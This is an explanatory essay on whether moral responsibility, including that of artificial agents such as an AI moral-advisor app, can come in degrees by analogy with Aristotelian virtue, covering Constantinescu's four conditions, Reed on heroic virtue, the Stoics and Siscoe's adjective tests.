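# Degrees of Moral Responsibility in Artificial Agents and the Analogy with Degrees of Virtue

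## What do moral responsibility, moral agency and virtue mean?

An artificial agent is a computer system that pursues goals by choosing actions, such as an AI model that uses tools. Philosophers disagree about whether such a system could ever deserve blame for what it does. In 2022 the philosopher Mihaela Constantinescu and colleagues suggested that this question may not have a yes-or-no answer. They argued that because Aristotle's virtues come in degrees, moral responsibility may too, so an artificial agent might be partly responsible for an action without having the standing of a normal adult. The argument draws on modern work about responsibility and on Aristotle's ethics, which both use ordinary words in narrow senses.

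### Responsibility and moral agency

An agent is morally responsible for an action or its outcome if the agent can deserve praise or blame for it. "Responsibility" can also mean an obligation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility* includes the example of someone saying that the United States has a moral responsibility to assist Ukraine, meaning that the country ought to do so. "Responsible" can also praise someone's character, as when a parent calls a babysitter responsible.

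Moral responsibility also differs from causal and legal responsibility. Suppose a woman parks on a hill and pulls the handbrake, which a garage botched repairing the week before. The cable snaps in the night, and the car rolls into a neighbour's wall. She is at least partly causally responsible, since the wall would still be standing if she had parked elsewhere. She may also be legally responsible, because a legal system can make a car's owner or her insurer pay for the damage regardless of fault. But she took the care that anyone could expect and had no way of knowing about the cable, so a neighbour who understood this would have no grounds for blaming her. Someone can also be morally responsible without being legally responsible. A man who breaks a promise to visit a friend in hospital because something more enjoyable came up deserves some blame, but a court would not hold him liable.

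Some philosophers have treated praise and blame purely as tools for improving conduct, rather than as something people deserve. Moritz Schlick argued in 1930 that asking who is responsible means asking whom a punishment or reward would usefully influence. By that standard, a well-trained dog might count as morally responsible. Most later writers have found this account incomplete, because blame concerns what a particular person has done, whether or not it changes anybody's behaviour.

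A moral agent is a being that can be morally responsible for what it does. If a being is a moral agent, it makes sense to ask whether it is to blame for a particular act, but its agency alone does not settle the answer. Normal adults have full moral agency, which means that others can hold them responsible without any general reservation. Most people think that animals and very young children are not moral agents at all.

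### Control and knowledge

Philosophers usually name two conditions for a moral agent to be responsible for one particular act, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Condition for Moral Responsibility* (2018). The agent must have had enough control over the act and been sufficiently aware of what she was doing.

Many philosophers have understood control as the ability to have done otherwise. Harry Frankfurt's 1969 counterexample made this view harder to maintain. Jones is considering an action. Unknown to him, Black wants him to do it and will interfere with his thinking if he wavers. Jones does not waver, so Black never interferes. Jones could not have done otherwise, yet he acted on his own and seems responsible. Critics reply that Black could be certain what Jones would do only if something already determined it, and whether anyone is responsible for an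 action determined in this way is the point in dispute.

John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza agreed with Frankfurt and argued that Jones is responsible because the process behind his action responds to reasons. Reasons against the action could lead Jones, left to himself, to act differently, whereas a hypnotised person would do the same thing regardless. Reasons-responsiveness is the ability to recognise reasons for and against acting and to act on them. Fischer and Ravizza require a moderate degree of it. A responsible person may miss some good reasons, but the reasons she notices must form an intelligible pattern and include some moral ones.

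The knowledge condition is no simpler. Suppose John presses a button on a gym wall, which starts the treadmill Mary is standing on, and she falls and breaks an arm. Before blaming him, one might want John to have been aware of four things: that he was starting the treadmill with Mary on it, that doing so was wrong (or at least had the features that made it wrong), that she might get hurt, and that he could have left the button alone. Philosophers dispute the details of all four, and they doubt that the awareness has to amount to strict knowledge. Gideon Rosen describes a man who poisons his wife with arsenic bought from a chemist notorious for selling sugar to would-be poisoners. The man did not strictly know that the powder was arsenic, because he had no good grounds for believing it, but he is no less to blame.

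Ignorance does not always excuse someone. If John thought the button worked the lights because he ignored a sign saying "Caution: activates treadmill", most people would still blame him. Michael Zimmerman has asked what makes John blameworthy for ignoring the sign. If John must have been aware that ignoring it was wrong, and careless people seldom are, then far fewer wrongdoers deserve blame than most people think. Many philosophers take this as a reason to relax the awareness requirement. For example, a babysitter who forgets an infant's allergy and serves the wrong food still seems blameworthy, even though she was not thinking of the allergy at the time.

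### Excuses and exemptions

In one variation of the gym story, a colleague with a grudge against Mary tells John that the button controls the lights, and John has no reason to doubt it. In another, a toddler wanders in and presses the button. Mary's arm is broken in both versions, and neither John nor the toddler is to blame, but for different reasons.

John has an excuse, a consideration that lessens or removes blame for one act. P. F. Strawson's essay "Freedom and Resentment" (1962) explains why it works. Resentment is a response to ill will or disregard, and John's story shows that he had neither. He remains someone from whom Mary can demand consideration, and if he presses the button tomorrow, now knowing what it does, she can resent it. The toddler has an exemption. Nobody can reasonably demand of a toddler the regard for others that they demand of John, so blame has no foothold, whatever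 the toddler did and for whatever motive. Adults supervise and teach a toddler instead. Strawson also counted as exempt some people with severe mental illness, at least for a time. (Gary Watson later supplied the two labels.)

Excuses clearly come in degrees. If John had half-suspected the colleague, the deception would excuse him less. Exemptions, as Strawson describes them, seem to be all or nothing, although his phrase about time suggests complications.

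### Aristotle on voluntary action and choice

Aristotle starts from a similar practice in the *Nicomachean Ethics*, written about 350 BC. People praise and blame voluntary actions, but they pardon involuntary ones and sometimes pity the person who did them. He says an action can be involuntary for two reasons, force and ignorance.

Aristotle calls an action forced when its origin lies outside the agent, who contributes nothing to it. *Nicomachean Ethics Book 3* (trans. H. Rackham, 1934) gives the example of a ship's captain whom the weather carries off course. Actions done under threat do not meet this standard. Aristotle imagines a tyrant who holds a man's parents and children and will kill them unless the man does something shameful. He compares this case with throwing cargo overboard in a storm, which no one would do for its own sake but any sensible person would do to save the crew. He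 calls such actions "mixed" but considers them closer to voluntary, because the agent chooses the act at that moment and the movement of his limbs begins in him.

Whether the act is voluntary does not settle how to judge it. People may praise someone who endures disgrace for a great end but blame someone who endures it for a trivial one. They pardon someone who gives in to pressure that no human being could withstand. But no threat can excuse certain acts. Aristotle finds it absurd that Alcmaeon, in a play by Euripides, pleads that he was forced to kill his mother. Aristotle offers no rule for weighing what was done against what was at stake, because he thinks particular cases differ too much.

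Aristotle holds that an act is involuntary if the agent did not know the particular circumstances and regrets the act on learning the truth. For example, a man gives a patient a drink to save him and it kills him, or a woman mistakes her own son for an enemy. If the agent feels no regret, Aristotle calls the act only "not voluntary". He does not excuse ignorance of right and wrong, because he thinks wickedness consists of such ignorance. He also does not excuse a drunk man who does not know what he is doing, because the man had the power not to get drunk, and he mentions laws that doubled the penalty for drunk offenders.

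For Aristotle, a voluntary act originates in an agent who knows the circumstances. Simkulet (2015), in *On Derivative Moral Responsibility and the Epistemic Connection Required for Moral Responsibility*, reads this as a control condition joined to an awareness condition, which brings Aristotle close to the modern pair of conditions. Constantinescu (2013), in *Attributions of moral responsibility*, had already concluded that corporations can satisfy Aristotelian conditions, as "secondary moral agents". The 2022 argument uses four conditions: causation, freedom, knowledge and deliberation.

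The concept of deliberation comes from Aristotle's account of choice. He defines a choice as a desire, reached through deliberation, for something in one's own power. Deliberation concerns the means to an end. A doctor, for example, takes the goal of healing as given and reasons backwards from health to what would produce it, until she arrives at something she can do now. Choice is narrower than voluntary action, since Aristotle says that children and animals act voluntarily but do not choose. But if voluntary acts attract praise and blame, a toddler who voluntarily grabs a toy should be open to blame, which few people would accept. One possible answer is that voluntariness is only part of what blame requires, and choice is another part. Aristotle does at least hold that choices reveal character better than actions do.

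### Virtue and practical wisdom

A virtue is a settled disposition to notice, feel, choose and act in certain ways, and for certain reasons. *Virtue Ethics* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2003) uses the example of honesty, which takes more than not cheating. A shopkeeper who gives correct change for fear of getting caught lacks the virtue, because he isn't acting on the thought that cheating would be dishonest.

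According to Aristotle, nobody is born with virtues in this sense. Throwing a stone upwards ten thousand times cannot train it to rise, but people can change through practice. They become builders by building, lyre-players by playing the lyre, and just by doing just acts. This seems circular, since a person who does just acts would seem to be just already. Aristotle replies that someone can produce a correct sentence by luck or at another's prompting without being a grammarian. Similarly, a just act shows that a person is just only if she knows what she is doing, chooses the act for its own sake, and acts from a firm and unchanging character.

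Aristotle holds people responsible for their character because they form it through practice. A man who has made himself unjust cannot become just by wishing it, any more than he can call back a stone he has thrown, but becoming unjust was up to him, as throwing the stone was. Still, people have less control over their character than over their acts. According to the Standard Ebooks edition of *Book III*, they control their acts from beginning to end but only the beginnings of their habits, which then grow as a disease does.

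Virtue requires practical wisdom (*phronesis* in Greek) as well as good habits, because situations vary. Practical wisdom is the ability to judge well what to do in particular circumstances. Courage, for example, lies between cowardice and rashness, but no one can find the right point just by taking the middle. Similarly, if ten pounds of food are too much for an athlete and two too little, a trainer will not automatically prescribe six, which may be too little for a champion wrestler and too much for a beginner. Aristotle observes that young people can become mathematicians but not practically wise, because practical wisdom comes with experience.

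Aristotle distinguishes practical wisdom from cleverness, the ability to achieve whatever goal one has. A clever person with bad ends is merely cunning, whereas practical wisdom also requires good ends. Full virtue, in turn, requires practical wisdom. Children can be kind or brave by temperament, which Aristotle calls natural virtue, but without judgement these traits do damage, as a strong body stumbles badly when it cannot see. A modern example is the well-meaning adolescent who hides a painful truth from the person who most needs to hear it. Full virtue therefore requires both a good disposition and judgement, whether or not it comes in degrees.

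### What "degree" can measure

Discussions of degrees of responsibility can fail to distinguish an agent's capacity, its responsibility for one act, and the seriousness of the wrong. An agent's degree of capacity is how far it has the abilities that responsibility requires, such as foresight, self-control and a grasp of moral reasons. Its degree of responsibility is how far it is responsible for a particular action or outcome. The seriousness of a wrong depends on what the act does to its victim. *What Is an Excuse?* (Kelly, 2018) separates the judgement that an act is wrong from the judgement that the agent is to blame for it. An act can be wrong even if the agent is not to blame at all.

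A person's degree of responsibility can vary even when their capacity and the outcome stay the same. For example, a woman hands her elderly father the wrong tablet when he is due to take his heart medicine, and he dies. If the pharmacy put the wrong tablets in the bottle, she bears no responsibility for his death. If she was in a hurry and did not read the label, she bears some. If she read it and wanted him dead, she is fully responsible.

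If she knowingly skips his tablet once to avoid missing a film, and he has a bad night but recovers, she is as fully responsible for this as she would be for the murder, though the wrong is far smaller. Now suppose her nine-year-old son swaps the tablet for a mint as a joke, knowing that his grandfather needs the medicine. The boy has less capacity than his mother, but he is more responsible for the swap than she is for a death caused by the pharmacy's mistake.

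Philosophers disagree about whether consequences affect how blameworthy a person is. Suppose the hurried daughter gives her father the wrong tablet, but it turns out to be harmless. Many people would blame her less than if he had died. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to The Epistemic Condition for Moral Responsibility*, Zimmerman denies that consequences make a person any more blameworthy. On this view, if her father dies, the scope of her responsibility is wider because she is responsible for one more thing, but the degree of her responsibility is no higher.

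## What is the argument from degrees of virtue to degrees of responsibility?

The argument takes up one paragraph of *Blame It on the AI?* (Constantinescu, Vică and colleagues, 2022), a paper on the narrower question of whether an "artificial moral advisor" could be to blame for what people do on its advice. The advisor is a hypothetical phone app that learns its user's values and advises him on moral decisions. In the main example, Adam's father is in a coma after a car accident. Doctors can let him die and use his organs to save three people, or they can intervene, which might give him another ten years of poor health. Adam does what the app suggests. *Blame It on the AI?* concludes that Adam is fully responsible for the decision and that the app is not responsible at all. The claim about degrees is part of the general account of responsibility behind that conclusion.

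### The four conditions

Constantinescu and colleagues hold that responsibility requires both voluntary action and deliberate choice, a view Constantinescu put forward in the 2013 article on corporations. This view explains why the toddler who grabs a toy is not to blame. Other scholars, such as Sarah Broadie, think voluntariness is enough. Constantinescu and colleagues suggest that the disagreement may arise because Aristotle discusses voluntary action at length and introduces deliberate choice only later.

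They then divide voluntariness into three parts, one for each thing that can destroy it. Aristotle names force and ignorance, and they add compulsion, which they take from his "mixed" actions, such as obeying the tyrant. Treating compulsion as an excuse is more lenient than Aristotle's own view, but they accept it only if the person took no pleasure in the act, the pressure was more than a human being could withstand, and refusing would have done more harm.

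With deliberation added, this makes four conditions. Suppose a sluice keeper opens a gate on a river, and the water drowns a farmer's sheep. She is responsible for their deaths if she meets all of these:

1. Causation: she brought about the outcome through something she started and controlled, or through a failure to act that was under her control. She fails this condition if a rusted chain snapped and the gate fell open by itself.
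2. Freedom: she acted on her own will and intention, without physical or psychological coercion. She fails it if a landowner held a gun to her head.
3. Knowledge: she knew the relevant details of the situation. The standard is what someone in her position could reasonably know, so she has a defence if the farmer moved the sheep overnight without telling anyone, but not if she simply didn't look.
4. Deliberation: she is able to judge what acting or not acting would mean morally, given her purpose. An adult can weigh the sheep against the houses upstream that would otherwise flood. A four-year-old who pulled the lever could not.

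### Why the order matters

Constantinescu and colleagues arrange the conditions in a hierarchy. An entity that meets the causation and freedom conditions is an agent, because it can start an action and carry it through on its own intention. The authors call this autonomy, and say that an AI's autonomy depends on what the system itself does, as opposed to what people do with it, and on the range of actions it can choose from. An agent that also meets the knowledge and deliberation conditions is a moral agent, which can make the right moral decision for its situation and give moral reasons for it. Causation and freedom specify what modern philosophers call the control condition, and knowledge and deliberation specify the awareness condition.

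The ability to act comes first because nothing can act rightly or wrongly without it. Suppose a system could predict every effect of opening the gate and discuss the ethics of it well, but could not start anything itself. By the paper's standard, it might have some moral worth, but it would not be a moral agent. The paper claims that debates about AI often miss this because people find it easier to credit a machine with knowledge and deliberation than with free action.

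*Authorship responsibilities of scientists who use AI research agents* (2026) relies on the same order. In its example, a three-year-old who breaks a plate in a gift shop causes the damage but is not morally responsible for it, because he cannot make decisions based on moral principles. However, the paper requires only the ability to cause things to happen for agency, whereas Constantinescu and colleagues also require intention and the absence of coercion.

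If an entity needs freedom to be an agent at all, then the sluice keeper stops being an agent while the landowner points the gun at her. Yet she plainly acts, since she weighs her life against the sheep and turns the wheel. A footnote in *Blame It on the AI?* gives most of the answer by separating causation, which concerns what an entity can do in general, from freedom, which concerns the particular occasion. The keeper still has a general ability to act freely, but the gun prevents her from using it on this occasion.

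One could draw the same distinction between having an ability and using it on a particular occasion for every condition, but the paper does not do so consistently. In its summary of Aristotle, a responsible agent acts on deliberation, but in its own list of conditions she only has to be able to deliberate. A tired keeper who is able to deliberate but opened the gate without thinking would meet the paper's condition but not Aristotle's.

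### The Moral Responsibility Test

The authors turn the conditions into a flowchart called the Moral Responsibility Test. It has four yes-or-no questions, one for each condition, in the order above. If all four answers are yes, the verdict is that the respondent is a responsible agent. If any answer is no, the verdict is that she is not. The authors also wrote the flowchart as simple code, which an advice app could use with its user. They intend the test for deciding both whether an entity can be responsible in general and whether a person is responsible for a particular outcome.

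In logical terms the test is a conjunction. If C, F, K and D stand for a yes to each question and R for the verdict "responsible", then

R = C and F and K and D.

A respondent must meet every condition to pass, so the order of the conditions does not affect who passes. The hierarchy matters only for explaining a failure. A respondent that fails the causation question is not an agent, while one that fails the deliberation question is an agent but not a moral one. The flowchart gives the same verdict in both cases.

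The test also doesn't allow for degrees. If the keeper's manager had hinted that she would lose her job unless she opened the gate, she would have been under some pressure, but she would still have to answer yes or no to the question about coercion. Constantinescu and colleagues acknowledge that they provide only "a minimal structure", which records the order of the conditions but not their weight. They say more code or machine learning could extend it.

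### The argument step by step

Just before presenting the test, the authors raise the question of whether an entity could meet each condition to a certain degree. They answer in one sentence: given that Aristotelian virtues admit of degrees, "we might as well conclude" that being responsible does too. Set out in full, the reasoning seems to be this:

1. Virtues, as Aristotle understands them, come in degrees.
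2. To be morally responsible is to meet the four conditions.
3. An entity can meet each condition to a greater or lesser degree.
4. So moral responsibility comes in degrees.

Someone can meet a condition for responsibility to a greater or lesser degree. The keeper may be certain that there are sheep in the field, suspect it, or have only heard a rumour. The pressure on her can range from a hint to a threat at gunpoint. Her causal role can also be partial, though this is less obvious, because she might share control of the gate with a colleague or have limited control because of a faulty motor. The ability to deliberate develops over many years of childhood.

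The conclusion still does not follow. A status can depend on something that comes in degrees and yet be all or nothing itself. For example, a fairground may require riders to be at least 1.2 metres tall. Height comes in degrees, but a child of 1.19 metres cannot ride at all. Responsibility might work the same way, with a threshold for each condition. To rule this out, the argument needs the further premise that how responsible someone is depends on how far she meets the conditions, not just on whether she reaches the thresholds.

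The comparison with virtue is probably meant to fill this gap, though the authors do not say so. Honesty also depends on things that come in degrees, such as the strength of a habit and the soundness of a person's judgement, and the authors assume that someone can be more or less virtuous. If virtue is not all-or-nothing, as admission to the fairground ride is, perhaps responsibility isn't either.

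Another paper by the same four philosophers, *Children-Robot Friendship, Moral Agency, and Aristotelian Virtue Development* (Constantinescu, Uszkai and colleagues 2022), connects virtue and responsibility more tightly. It says that on Aristotle's view, people are open to praise or blame only when they act from virtue or vice. In that case, differences in virtue could carry over directly to responsibility. But the claim that moral responsibility comes in degrees may not depend on virtue. A later passage in *Blame It on the AI?* simply states the claim, citing the business ethicist Richard De George.

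They also find it impossible to offer a mathematical formula for the threshold at which an entity meets the conditions well enough to count as responsible. Such a formula would need a score for each of the four conditions, a way of combining the scores, and a cut-off. They attempt none of these, and they do not argue that nobody else could.

They also claim that the conditions should serve as rules of thumb, which are usually reliable guides to judgement but can be set aside in a given case. An investigator looking into the drowned sheep would ask all four questions and consider how firmly she could answer each. She would then judge the case as a whole, without adding up the answers.

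### "Fully meet" and "partly responsible"

The authors point out that virtues come in degrees, but that nobody counts as virtuous before acquiring virtues through practice. They infer that an entity cannot be a moral agent, "and thus be ascribed moral responsibility", unless it can fully meet the four conditions. But they then write that an entity may "instead" be partly responsible, just as someone may be virtuous to some extent. If responsibility requires fully meeting the conditions, it is unclear how an entity that only partly meets them could be responsible.

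"Fully" presumably means something like "as well as a normal adult does", not "perfectly". The authors do call an entity that meets the knowledge and deliberation conditions practically wise, which is a high standard. But they also assume that adults in full possession of their mental capacities generally meet all four conditions, and most adults have patchy knowledge and make some poor judgements.

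"Partly responsible" can then mean two things. On a narrow reading, only full moral agents can be partly responsible, when circumstances stop them from using their abilities, as with the keeper under pressure from her manager. On a wide reading, beings that fall short of full moral agency can be partly responsible too. A nine-year-old who opened the gate for fun would bear some responsibility for what happened to the sheep, though less than an adult who did the same.

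On the narrow reading, the claim is that excuses come in degrees, which few people would dispute, and exemptions can stay all or nothing. The wide reading is more controversial. It implies that exemptions also come in degrees, so an agent's degree of capacity limits how responsible it can be for anything it does.

The choice between the narrow and wide readings makes a large difference for AI. Suppose an artificial agent decides when to open the gate, within limits that its operators set. Its sensors miss part of the field, and it has only a rough grasp of why it is bad to drown animals. On the narrow reading, it bears no responsibility for the sheep. Even large improvements would not change that until the agent met the adult standard, when it would become open to full blame all at once. On the wide reading, the agent might bear a little responsibility now and more after each improvement.

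The sentence about fully meeting the conditions favours the narrow reading, because it makes responsibility depend on moral agency. So does the case the authors add at the end of the paragraph, in which a full moral agent is occasionally unable to meet the conditions completely and then has a lower degree of responsibility.

Their related papers do not settle the matter. In the paper on children and robots, Constantinescu and colleagues say that children are "not yet moral agents" because they lack deliberation, which seems to leave the nine-year-old with no responsibility. But they also call children "not yet full moral agents", which allows for some responsibility. In *Do GenAI avatars open new responsibility gaps?*, Constantinescu (2025) argues that a user who cannot veto the actions of an AI avatar that speaks and acts for them has diminished agency and therefore diminished responsibility.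 Such users are typically full moral agents in poor conditions, which the narrow reading requires and the wide reading allows.

The wording of the original paragraph fits the wide reading better. "Instead" suggests that partial responsibility is for entities that do not qualify as moral agents, and the authors present the case of the full agent in poor conditions as an additional point. A later passage in *Blame It on the AI?* is stronger evidence. The authors explain there why they checked the advice app against all four conditions, when one failure would have been enough to deny it moral agency. One of their reasons is that an entity may be partly responsible, depending on how far it meets each condition. On the narrow reading this would make no sense, since an app that was not a full moral agent could not be partly responsible however well it did on the rest. (The app's own result is no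 help in choosing between the readings, because the authors find that it meets none of the conditions.)

The wide reading requires "moral responsibility" to mean full responsibility in the sentence about fully meeting the conditions. This is a fairly small change, since the phrase "(full) moral agent" appears a few lines later, which suggests that "full" is sometimes left out. The text therefore supports the wide reading somewhat better, although it does not rule out the narrow one, which would have taken only a sentence.

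The wide reading also needs a limit. The paper says earlier that entities able to satisfy only "part of the conditions" are at most subjects of moral worth, like animals. This most naturally describes an entity that meets some conditions and not others, so an entity could be partly responsible only if it met every condition to some degree. Excellent knowledge could not make up for a complete lack of freedom. If the four conditions were each scored from 0 to 1, averaging the scores would wrongly give 0.75 to an agent with 0 for freedom and 1 for everything else. Taking the lowest score, or multiplying the scores, would correctly give 0.

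*Robot Responsibility and Moral Community* (2021) instead allows for responsible machines by lowering the standard for everyone. On this view, an agent can be praised or blamed as long as it is sensitive to approval and disapproval and reliably behaves as society expects, whatever its reasons and intentions. A robot with this limited moral agency could be responsible enough to take part in practices of praise and blame. The artificial agent at the sluice might qualify if criticism made it operate the gate more carefully. Constantinescu and colleagues, even on the wide reading, would also require some ability to judge the moral significance of opening the gate.

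## Does virtue come in degrees?

The argument for degrees of responsibility assumes that Aristotle's virtues come in degrees, but Aristotle was more cautious. In the *Categories*, a work on the kinds of thing one can say about a subject, he observes that most qualities vary in degree. One thing can be whiter than another, and one man can be more just than another. He then mentions people who think that justice itself is always the same and that people differ only in how far they have it. Aristotle doesn't say whether they are right, but he considers it beyond dispute that one man can be more just than another, as one can be healthier or know more grammar. Shapes do not vary in this way. Everything that fits the definition of a circle is equally circular, and a square is no more a circle than an oblong is.

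The argument about responsibility concerns how responsible a particular agent is, so it doesn't require justice itself to vary. The premise does require that some just people are less just than others, and showing that one person is "more just" than another isn't enough to establish this. A burglar who leaves the rent money behind may be more just than one who takes everything, yet neither is just. If all comparisons of virtue were like this, people could be nearer to virtue or further from it, but nobody could have virtue to a lesser degree.

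### Passages on both sides

The *Nicomachean Ethics* contains support for both answers. In Book 10, Aristotle replies to philosophers who argue that pleasure is not good because good things are determinate, whereas pleasure admits of degrees. He answers that the virtues would then admit of degrees too, because people are plainly more or less just or courageous, and can act more or less justly. He adds that health admits of degrees without being indeterminate, since the balance that makes a body healthy can slacken up to a point while the body remains healthy.

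The comparison with health supports the premise, since a less healthy person may still be healthy. But Aristotle is discussing pleasure here, and his remark about justice partly reports how people talk. He gives stronger evidence when discussing friendship, where he says that an excellent person does not become friends with someone of higher standing unless the other also surpasses him in virtue. The philosopher Doug Reed points out in *Degrees of virtue in the Nicomachean Ethics* (2017) that both people in this example seem to have genuine virtue.

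Aristotle also gives reasons to doubt that virtue comes in degrees. In Book 2 of the *Nicomachean Ethics*, he says that people are "good in only one way, but bad in many ways", because virtue aims at the mean, the right point between too much and too little, and there are many ways to miss it. He also denies that anyone can have too much or too little courage. Courage is already an extreme in terms of goodness, which seems to rule out any higher degree of it. In Book 6, he says that anyone with practical wisdom has all the virtues, which rules out being partly virtuous by having some without the others.

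Reed concludes that no collection of passages can settle the matter, and looks instead at whether degrees of virtue would fit the rest of Aristotle's ethics.

### Natural virtue is a different kind of thing

Aristotle treats the natural virtue he finds in children as different in kind from full virtue, so Reed denies that it is a low degree of the same thing. Suppose a ten-year-old jumps into a harbour to rescue a dog. She lacks the judgement to tell a risk worth taking from a foolish one, and being bolder would not give her that judgement but only make her willing to jump into rougher water.

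Self-control isn't a low degree of virtue either. A self-controlled person has to resist bad desires to do the right thing, whereas a virtuous person does not. Reed treats virtue, self-control, lack of self-control and vice as four distinct conditions rather than points on a single scale.

None of this shows that true virtue is all or nothing. In *Book 8*, Aristotle criticises people who infer that there is only one kind of friendship because friendship comes in degrees. He says that things that differ in kind can also come in degrees. So natural bravery and true courage could differ in kind even if each comes in degrees. The question about true courage is whether one of two lifeboat volunteers who both have it could have more than the other.

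### Heroic virtue

Reed finds the answer at the start of Book 7, where Aristotle lists six conditions of character. The three bad ones are vice, lack of self-control and a beastly or inhuman state. Their opposites are virtue, self-control and a superhuman virtue that Aristotle calls heroic and divine. His example is the Trojan prince Hector, whose father, Priam, says in Homer that Hector seemed to be the son of a god. Aristotle adds that such people are rare.

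According to Reed, heroic virtue is ordinary human virtue in its highest degree. If so, other good people have the same virtue in a lower degree, and true virtue has degrees. Many commentators disagree. J. O. Urmson and John Cooper, for example, think that Aristotle invented heroic virtue to give the beastly state an opposite. Reed replies that if heroically virtuous people are rare, some must exist. Other scholars identify heroic virtue with magnanimity, the virtue concerned with great honours. Reed objects that magnanimity is a single virtue with a single concern, whereas the other conditions on Aristotle's list cover a person's character as a whole. Heroic virtue also cannot be excellence in theoretical study, because the list is about character, not intellect.

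In the same passage, however, Aristotle says that a god has no virtue and that the divine state is higher than virtue, which suggests that heroic virtue might differ in kind from ordinary virtue. Reed answers that Aristotle is comparing exceptional people to gods without denying that they are human. Priam calls Hector exceptionally good, which sounds like he has more of a quality that other people also have. This reading is reasonable, but it relies heavily on about fifteen lines in which Aristotle never says what heroic virtue consists of.

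Reed has to fill this gap, and suggests three ways in which a heroically virtuous person might differ from an ordinary good one:

- She might take more pleasure in acting well. Aristotle says that fine actions are pleasant, or at least painless, for a good person, which leaves room for variation.
- She might never fail. Aristotle allows that a just person can occasionally act unjustly and remain just.
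- She might act well in circumstances that defeat everyone else, including the pressures that Aristotle says no human being could withstand.

The third suggestion is the least secure, because Aristotle says that nobody would hold out against such pressures. Reed replies that Aristotle means his ethical claims to hold only for the most part. The first two suggestions don't need this defence, and they also explain how virtue can have degrees when there is only one way to hit the mean. Both lifeboat volunteers may launch and turn back at the right moments, but one may do so more reliably and with a better will.

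### The fixed standard and the excess of virtue

Reed also answers two objections. One starts from Aristotle's use of the good person as a standard. In *Book 3*, Aristotle calls the good person "the norm and measure of things", because what seems good to her really is good. He likewise defines a courageous act as the sort of act a courageous person would do. But if some courageous people are more courageous than others, it is unclear who sets the standard. If the more courageous volunteer sets it, then what the other one does may not count as courageous at all.

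One reply is that all courageous people would do the same thing in the same situation, and differ only in how they do it. Another is that actions also come in degrees. A courageous act would then be what a courageous person does, and an exceptionally courageous act what an exceptionally courageous person does. The second reply requires giving up a single standard, but it fits Aristotle's remark in Book 10 that people can act more or less justly.

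The other objection comes from Aspasius, who wrote the earliest surviving commentary on the *Nicomachean Ethics*. It runs as follows:

1. Whatever comes in degrees can be deficient, intermediate or excessive.
2. An excess is always bad.
3. So if virtue came in degrees, a person could have too much of it, which would be bad.
4. But nobody can have too much virtue, so virtue does not come in degrees.

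Reed rejects both of the assumptions at the start. Against the first, he cites Aristotle's claim that there is no right amount of murder, because every murder is wrong. Yet some murders are surely worse than others, so a thing can come in degrees without having a mean. Aristotle does not say that murders vary in badness, but it would be odd for him to deny it. Virtue could be the reverse case, always good but sometimes better. Against the second assumption, Reed points out that Aristotle describes heroic virtue as an "excess" of virtue, using the same Greek word, *hyperbole*, and plainly regards it as good.

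Aspasius also needs to explain why Aristotle calls some people more generous than others. He suggests that in such comparisons only one of the two people has the virtue, as with the burglars. Reed replies that, according to ancient grammarians, a Greek comparative implies that both people have the quality. This makes Aspasius's reading strained but not impossible, since Aristotle could have used the comparative loosely.

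### The Stoics on falling short

The Stoics denied that virtue has degrees. They held that anyone who is not perfectly virtuous is vicious. Robert Weston Siscoe (2020), in *Stoic Virtue*, collects the comparisons they used. A man an arm's length below the surface is drowning just as much as a man five hundred fathoms down. A puppy about to open its eyes is as blind as a newborn one. A traveller one furlong from Canopus is no more in the city than one a hundred furlongs away.

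The Stoics compared virtue to the straightness of a stick, which is either straight or crooked. Unlike the Stoics, Aristotle keeps virtue and straightness separate. In the *Categories*, he counts straightness among the qualities of shape, which he thinks do not vary in degree, and puts the virtues in a different group. As Susanne Bobzien explains the Stoic position, a heap of sand can keep growing after it has become a heap, but a person who becomes virtuous is at once as virtuous as anybody can be.

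The Stoic view has the awkward result that nearly everyone who has ever lived is vicious. Julia Annas, a philosopher who works on ancient ethics and modern virtue theory, objects that it leaves no difference between a mediocre person and a monstrous one. Siscoe thinks the Stoics can answer her. Two drowning men can be at different depths, and the deeper one can swim upwards. In the same way, people who are not yet virtuous can be nearer to virtue or further from it, and can make progress towards it. The Stoics believed in moral progress and had a word, *prokopton*, for someone who was making it.

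However, the ancient biographer Diogenes Laertius reports that the Stoics took the comparison with a stick more literally, and denied that one man could be more just or more unjust than another. Siscoe presents this defence as a modern reconstruction rather than as history. It makes the Stoic view much easier to believe, because it allows for degrees among people who fall short of full virtue.

### Virtuous enough

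Some modern philosophers avoid the Stoic conclusion by setting a threshold below perfection. Christine Swanton defines a virtue as a disposition to respond to things "in an excellent or good enough way". Daniel Russell says that a person who is virtuous enough is genuinely virtuous, even if not perfectly virtuous. On this view, a person either reaches the threshold or does not, but those who reach it can still be virtuous to different degrees.

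Swanton also lets the threshold for virtue vary with circumstances, since scarcity, conflict and catastrophe make virtue harder to attain. The Roman Stoics, for example, tolerated slavery. Annas concludes that they were not fully virtuous, but worries that her standard may then be too high for anyone, because every society is unjust in some respect. If the threshold varies, a Roman who tolerated slavery could still have counted as virtuous given the society he lived in. This will not appeal to anyone who thinks that tolerating slavery was a serious failing in any society.

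In *The Demandingness of Virtue*, Siscoe argues that this solution misunderstands words such as "honest". The objection relies on a distinction linguists draw between two kinds of adjective. Both allow comparisons, such as "longer" and "straighter", but they differ in what it takes for the plain adjective to apply.

Relative adjectives, such as "long", have a threshold that shifts with context. Hair that is long for a baby would be short for an adult. Absolute adjectives depend on one end of a scale. For "straight", the object must be at the end, with no bend in it at all. For "bent", it only has to be off that end, so the slightest bend is enough. "Closed" and "open" form a similar pair. Siscoe uses four tests to tell the two kinds apart:

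- Pointing. If two pipes are both fairly short, one can still ask someone to "point to the long one", and the listener will pick the longer. If two sticks are both crooked, "point to the straight one" makes no sense, even if one is much less crooked. It makes sense only when one of them is perfectly straight.
- Small steps. It seems true that one centimetre can never turn something that is not long into something long. Repeating this step leads to the absurd result that nothing is long, or that everything is. With "straight" the puzzle cannot start, because removing the last degree of bend does make a stick straight.
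- "Completely". A stick can be completely straight, but a road cannot be completely long.
- Tightening. An engineer can reject a slightly curved antenna by saying that it needs to be straight. A builder who wants a girder of at least a hundred feet can't reject a ninety-foot one just by saying that it needs to be long.

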